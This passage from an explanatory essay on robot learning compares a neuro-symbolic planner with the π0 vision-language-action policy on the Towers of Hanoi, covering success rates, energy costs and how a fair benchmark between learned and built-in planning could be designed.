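1. A person demonstrates short skills, such as moving one block, and the system saves a picture of the scene before and after each.
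2. The person names each skill and says which pictures show the same situation.
3. The system draws a graph in which each situation is a point and each skill is an arrow between two points. It then merges redundant points.
4. A logic program looks for the simplest set of facts and action rules that would produce the same graph.
5. For each action, small neural networks learn the movements from the demonstrations.

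Write $\bar G$ for the graph from the demonstrations, and $G(\sigma,I)$ for the graph that a set of rules $\sigma$ produces with particular objects and starting facts $I$. The fourth stage looks for the simplest $\sigma$ that satisfies

$$G(\sigma,I)\cong\bar G$$

where $\cong$ means that the two graphs have the same structure. In the Towers of Hanoi, no arrow leads to a situation with a larger block on a smaller one. Rules that allowed this would produce extra arrows, so the program rejects them, and the system learns the restriction without anyone stating it. The method assumes that the graph is complete, because a legal move that is missing from it looks the same as a forbidden one.

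The learned rules also limit what each movement network receives. For an action $o$, its input is

$$\phi(s)=\{\,s(\varepsilon)-s(\text{hand})\mid \varepsilon\in E_o\,\}$$

Here $E_o$ is the set of objects that the action affects, and $s(\varepsilon)$ is the position of object $\varepsilon$. To move a block, the network needs only the positions of that block and its destination, measured from the robot's hand. It can therefore make the same movement in a different part of the table or with more blocks in the scene. This makes the skill easier to reuse, even without planning.

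Lorang and colleagues compared the neuro-symbolic system with three imitation learners that had no symbolic planner. All three failed the Towers of Hanoi completely, even after 500 demonstrations of the whole solution. The neuro-symbolic system solved the puzzle after learning only from demonstrations of single moves, although it had limited success with just five demonstrations. The same rules also carried over to larger puzzles, with up to seven blocks and five pegs, and Lorang and colleagues call those results encouraging.

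In a simulated forklift task with one pallet and nothing to plan, all the systems performed about equally well. This suggests that the system's advantage on other tasks came from its extra structure, not just from better training.

The comparison provides little evidence about VLAs because the imitation learners weren't general-purpose models with broad earlier training. All the systems also received noisy object positions, and every test took place in simulation.

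### The Towers of Hanoi with a VLA

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study from the same Tufts University laboratory, compared π0, a VLA, with a version of the neuro-symbolic system that estimated block positions from camera images. In the study's version of the puzzle, a simulated arm had to move a tower of numbered blocks, instead of disks, from the left platform to the right one.

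One fine-tuned version of π0 received the command "Play Towers of Hanoi" throughout. The other received one instruction at a time from a perfect plan, such as picking up the blue block. Both trained on 300 episodes, half of which were complete three-block games. The neuro-symbolic system trained on 50 demonstrations of moving a block, none of them a complete game.

The table shows each system's success rate and the rate expected from its success on single moves if every move were independent and the system always chose the right move. A three-block game takes seven moves and a four-block game takes 15. The first version of π0 succeeds on 87% of single moves, so its expected rate for a three-block game is $0.87^7\approx0.38$.

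| Test | π0, one command | π0, perfect plan | Neuro-symbolic system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single move | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three blocks, expected | 38% | 3% | 93% |
| Three blocks, actual | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four blocks, expected | 12% | Under 0.1% | 86% |
| Four blocks, actual | 0% | 0% | 78% |

With three blocks, the difference in success rates on single moves would produce almost exactly the gap between 34% and 95%. Duggan and colleagues also attribute most of π0's failures to inaccurate movements rather than to doing the steps in the wrong order. The comparison is therefore poor evidence that a VLA can't learn a sequence, especially as this version of π0 had trained on complete three-block games and may have memorised the solution.

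The result with four blocks is more informative. If movement errors had been the only problem, the first version of π0 would have won about one game in eight, but it won none. Both versions seemed to be playing the three-block game. With three blocks, the first move puts the smallest block on the right platform, but with four, it should go on the middle platform. Both kept carrying it to the right, and completed this step only when the block slipped out of the gripper over the middle platform.

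The second version received the correct instruction, in wording from its training data, and still carried out the familiar routine. This is the same failure as loading a bowl when someone asks for a plate. It shows that adding a planner doesn't help if the policy doesn't follow the plan. The researchers were surprised that this version did worse than the one without a plan. They suggest that the variety of training examples for each instruction made its movements less precise.

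An unnecessary conversion during training may also have made π0's movements worse. The standard fine-tuning software is designed for recordings of absolute positions, which it converts into relative movements, but these recordings already contained relative movements. Duggan and colleagues left the conversion on for the reported results. They say that switching it off didn't change the overall pattern, but even a few percentage points in the success rate of single moves would matter over a whole game. At 95% per move, π0 would win about 70% of three-block games.

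### The energy bill

Fine-tuning π0 on the single command took more than a day and a half and used 68.5 megajoules, or about 19 kilowatt-hours. Training the neuro-symbolic system took 34 minutes and used 0.85 megajoules, about an eightieth as much. During three-block games, π0 used nearly ten times as much energy per attempt as the neuro-symbolic system.

Matthias Scheutz, who leads the research, says in Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* that rules limit trial and error during learning. But both systems in this study learned from recordings instead. Much of the energy saving probably came from training small networks for one puzzle rather than adapting a model with more than two billion parameters. A general-purpose model may still justify its energy use if it can do hundreds of other jobs, which this experiment didn't test.

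### How much has to be built in

In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus sees the study as support for hybrid systems that use neural networks to recognise patterns and symbolic programs to plan. The results show that a hybrid can work well on this kind of task, but not that planning has to be built in.

Some evidence against that stronger claim comes from the same study. Duggan and colleagues gave GPT-5 the rules and pictures of the starting position and the goal, then asked for a plan. GPT-5 has no symbolic planner built in, yet it wrote the shortest possible plan in 84% of 50 attempts. Two much smaller models never wrote a valid one. The ability to order the steps can therefore come from training, at least for a puzzle this well known. But many textbooks and websites explain the Towers of Hanoi, so GPT-5 may have remembered the solution,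 just as π0.7 may have remembered an air fryer.

The choice between learning and building in is also less sharp than the debate suggests, because each system mixes the two differently.

| System | What engineers or users supply | What the system learns |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional symbolic planner | Facts, rules and the search | Nothing, although it can direct learned skills |
| Lorang and colleagues' system | The form of the rules, the search, skill names and matched pictures | The rules and the movements |
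| VQ-WM, the planner that searches a map learned from video | The search | The map and the movements |
| π0.7 with a coach | The steps, their order and their timing | How to carry out each instruction |

The neuro-symbolic system's main advantage in the four-block game was that it didn't have to learn how to search. It had learned the rules from smaller examples, but its search program already worked for puzzles of any size. VQ-WM's success on the same puzzle supports this interpretation, because VQ-WM had a built-in search but no symbolic rules.

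*NS-VLA* (2026) builds in less structure than a full planner. It turns the instruction into a plan of basic steps and keeps a pointer to the current one, so the VLA doesn't have to infer its progress from the camera images. The pointer wouldn't help if the plan left out opening the fryer, or if the VLA ignored the current step, as π0 did.

Connecting the plan more closely to the movements might solve the second problem. According to *Inference-Time Robot Behavior Steering through Physically-Aware Reconfiguration of Task-Structure* (2026), most hybrids put the symbolic part on top of a controller that they otherwise leave unchanged. The paper's system, ReStruct, works out how a user's preference changes the task's structure and uses the result to steer the controller's movements directly.

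### From a puzzle to a kitchen

The Towers of Hanoi suits a planner unusually well. A few rules describe every legal move, the camera can see everything that matters, and the goal is exact. The robot can also undo most mistakes by picking the block up again. In a kitchen, food may be out of sight in a drawer, nobody has listed all the rules, and the robot can't undo some mistakes, such as dropping an egg.

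Planners do work outside puzzles. Albinhassan and colleagues got excellent results in simulated homes, but their system started with a correct rule for every action. ReStruct's developers say that having people write the facts and rules sharply limited how well older planners could adapt. Chavan and colleagues applied their task graphs to clearing a workspace and handling surgical instruments, which both follow set procedures.

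Learning the rules from demonstrations leaves people fewer rules to write but adds other work. In Lorang and colleagues' method, a person has to decide which pictures show the same situation. This is easy with three blocks on three platforms, which have only 27 legal arrangements. It's much harder in a kitchen, where the person would have to decide whether a half-open fryer counts as open, and whether a potato on the counter counts as the same situation as a potato on a chopping board. A task with a new kind of tool or action also requires more demonstrations and more matched pictures.

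The puzzle is an equally poor test of the case for broad data. Supporters expect recombination to come from training on many different tasks, whereas π0 was fine-tuned on 300 episodes of one puzzle with coloured blocks. π0 had broad earlier training, but it is a 2024 model, and narrow fine-tuning can make a policy fall back on one routine. The experiment shows that adapting a VLA this way works badly. It doesn't show what a policy such as π0.7 could do, or whether π0 would improve if trained on paired demonstrations, which made π0.5 better at following changed instructions.

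π0.7's results have the opposite weakness. Its new tasks were realistic, but no planner attempted them, and nobody knows exactly what was in the training data. So each side has tested its own method mainly on tasks that suit it.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test would start with an audit of the training data. Researchers would search for recordings similar to each test task by comparing images, movements and step order, as well as labels. They would publish the closest matches and train a second copy of the policy without them. Retraining a large model is expensive, so it may be more practical to use a dataset small enough for people to check in full, if it still covers many different tasks.

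Both sides should finish their systems before anyone chooses the tasks, with no further training for a policy and no new facts, rules or skills for a planner. An outside group would then set the tasks, so that neither side could prepare for them, even unintentionally. If the test allows coaching or extra demonstrations afterwards, both sides should get equal time for them.

The two systems should also require equal human effort, which the number of demonstrations doesn't measure. In Duggan and colleagues' study, a program generated all the recordings, so making 300 instead of 50 took little extra work. The neuro-symbolic system also received information that π0 didn't, about which moves were possible between situations. A three-block game has 78 such moves, counting both directions, so the system may have learned more about the rules from this information than it could have from 50 recordings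 of single moves. A better measure of effort is the total hours people spend recording, labelling, writing rules, matching pictures, coaching and adjusting prompts. Broad training takes a lot of work before the first task but may add little for each later one, so the test should report the effort for the first task and for the hundredth.

Researchers should treat movement separately, because it accounted for most of the gap in the three-block game. Ideally, both systems would use the same learned skills. If that isn't possible, researchers should measure each system's success on single steps and calculate how far it would get with perfect choices, as in the table above.

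Finally, the test should include tasks with fixed rules, such as larger puzzles or packing fragile things on top of heavy ones, and open tasks, such as loading a fryer whose basket is missing. Within each group, the tasks should differ in how much of the sequence the training data already contains. The two sides would then make different predictions:

| What the training data contains | A policy that relies on close matches | A policy that recombines skills | A planner |
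|---|---|---|---|
| The whole task, with a different object | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Each pair of neighbouring steps, but never the whole task | Often fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Each step, but only on its own | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Each step on its own, when the task also depends on a fact missing from the planner's rules | Fails | May succeed | Fails |

If a broadly trained policy did nearly as well in the third row as in the first, that would be strong evidence that recombination can be learned. A steep drop would favour building recombination in, but only if the drop remained when a person repositioned the robot between steps, which would rule out bad handoffs as the cause.
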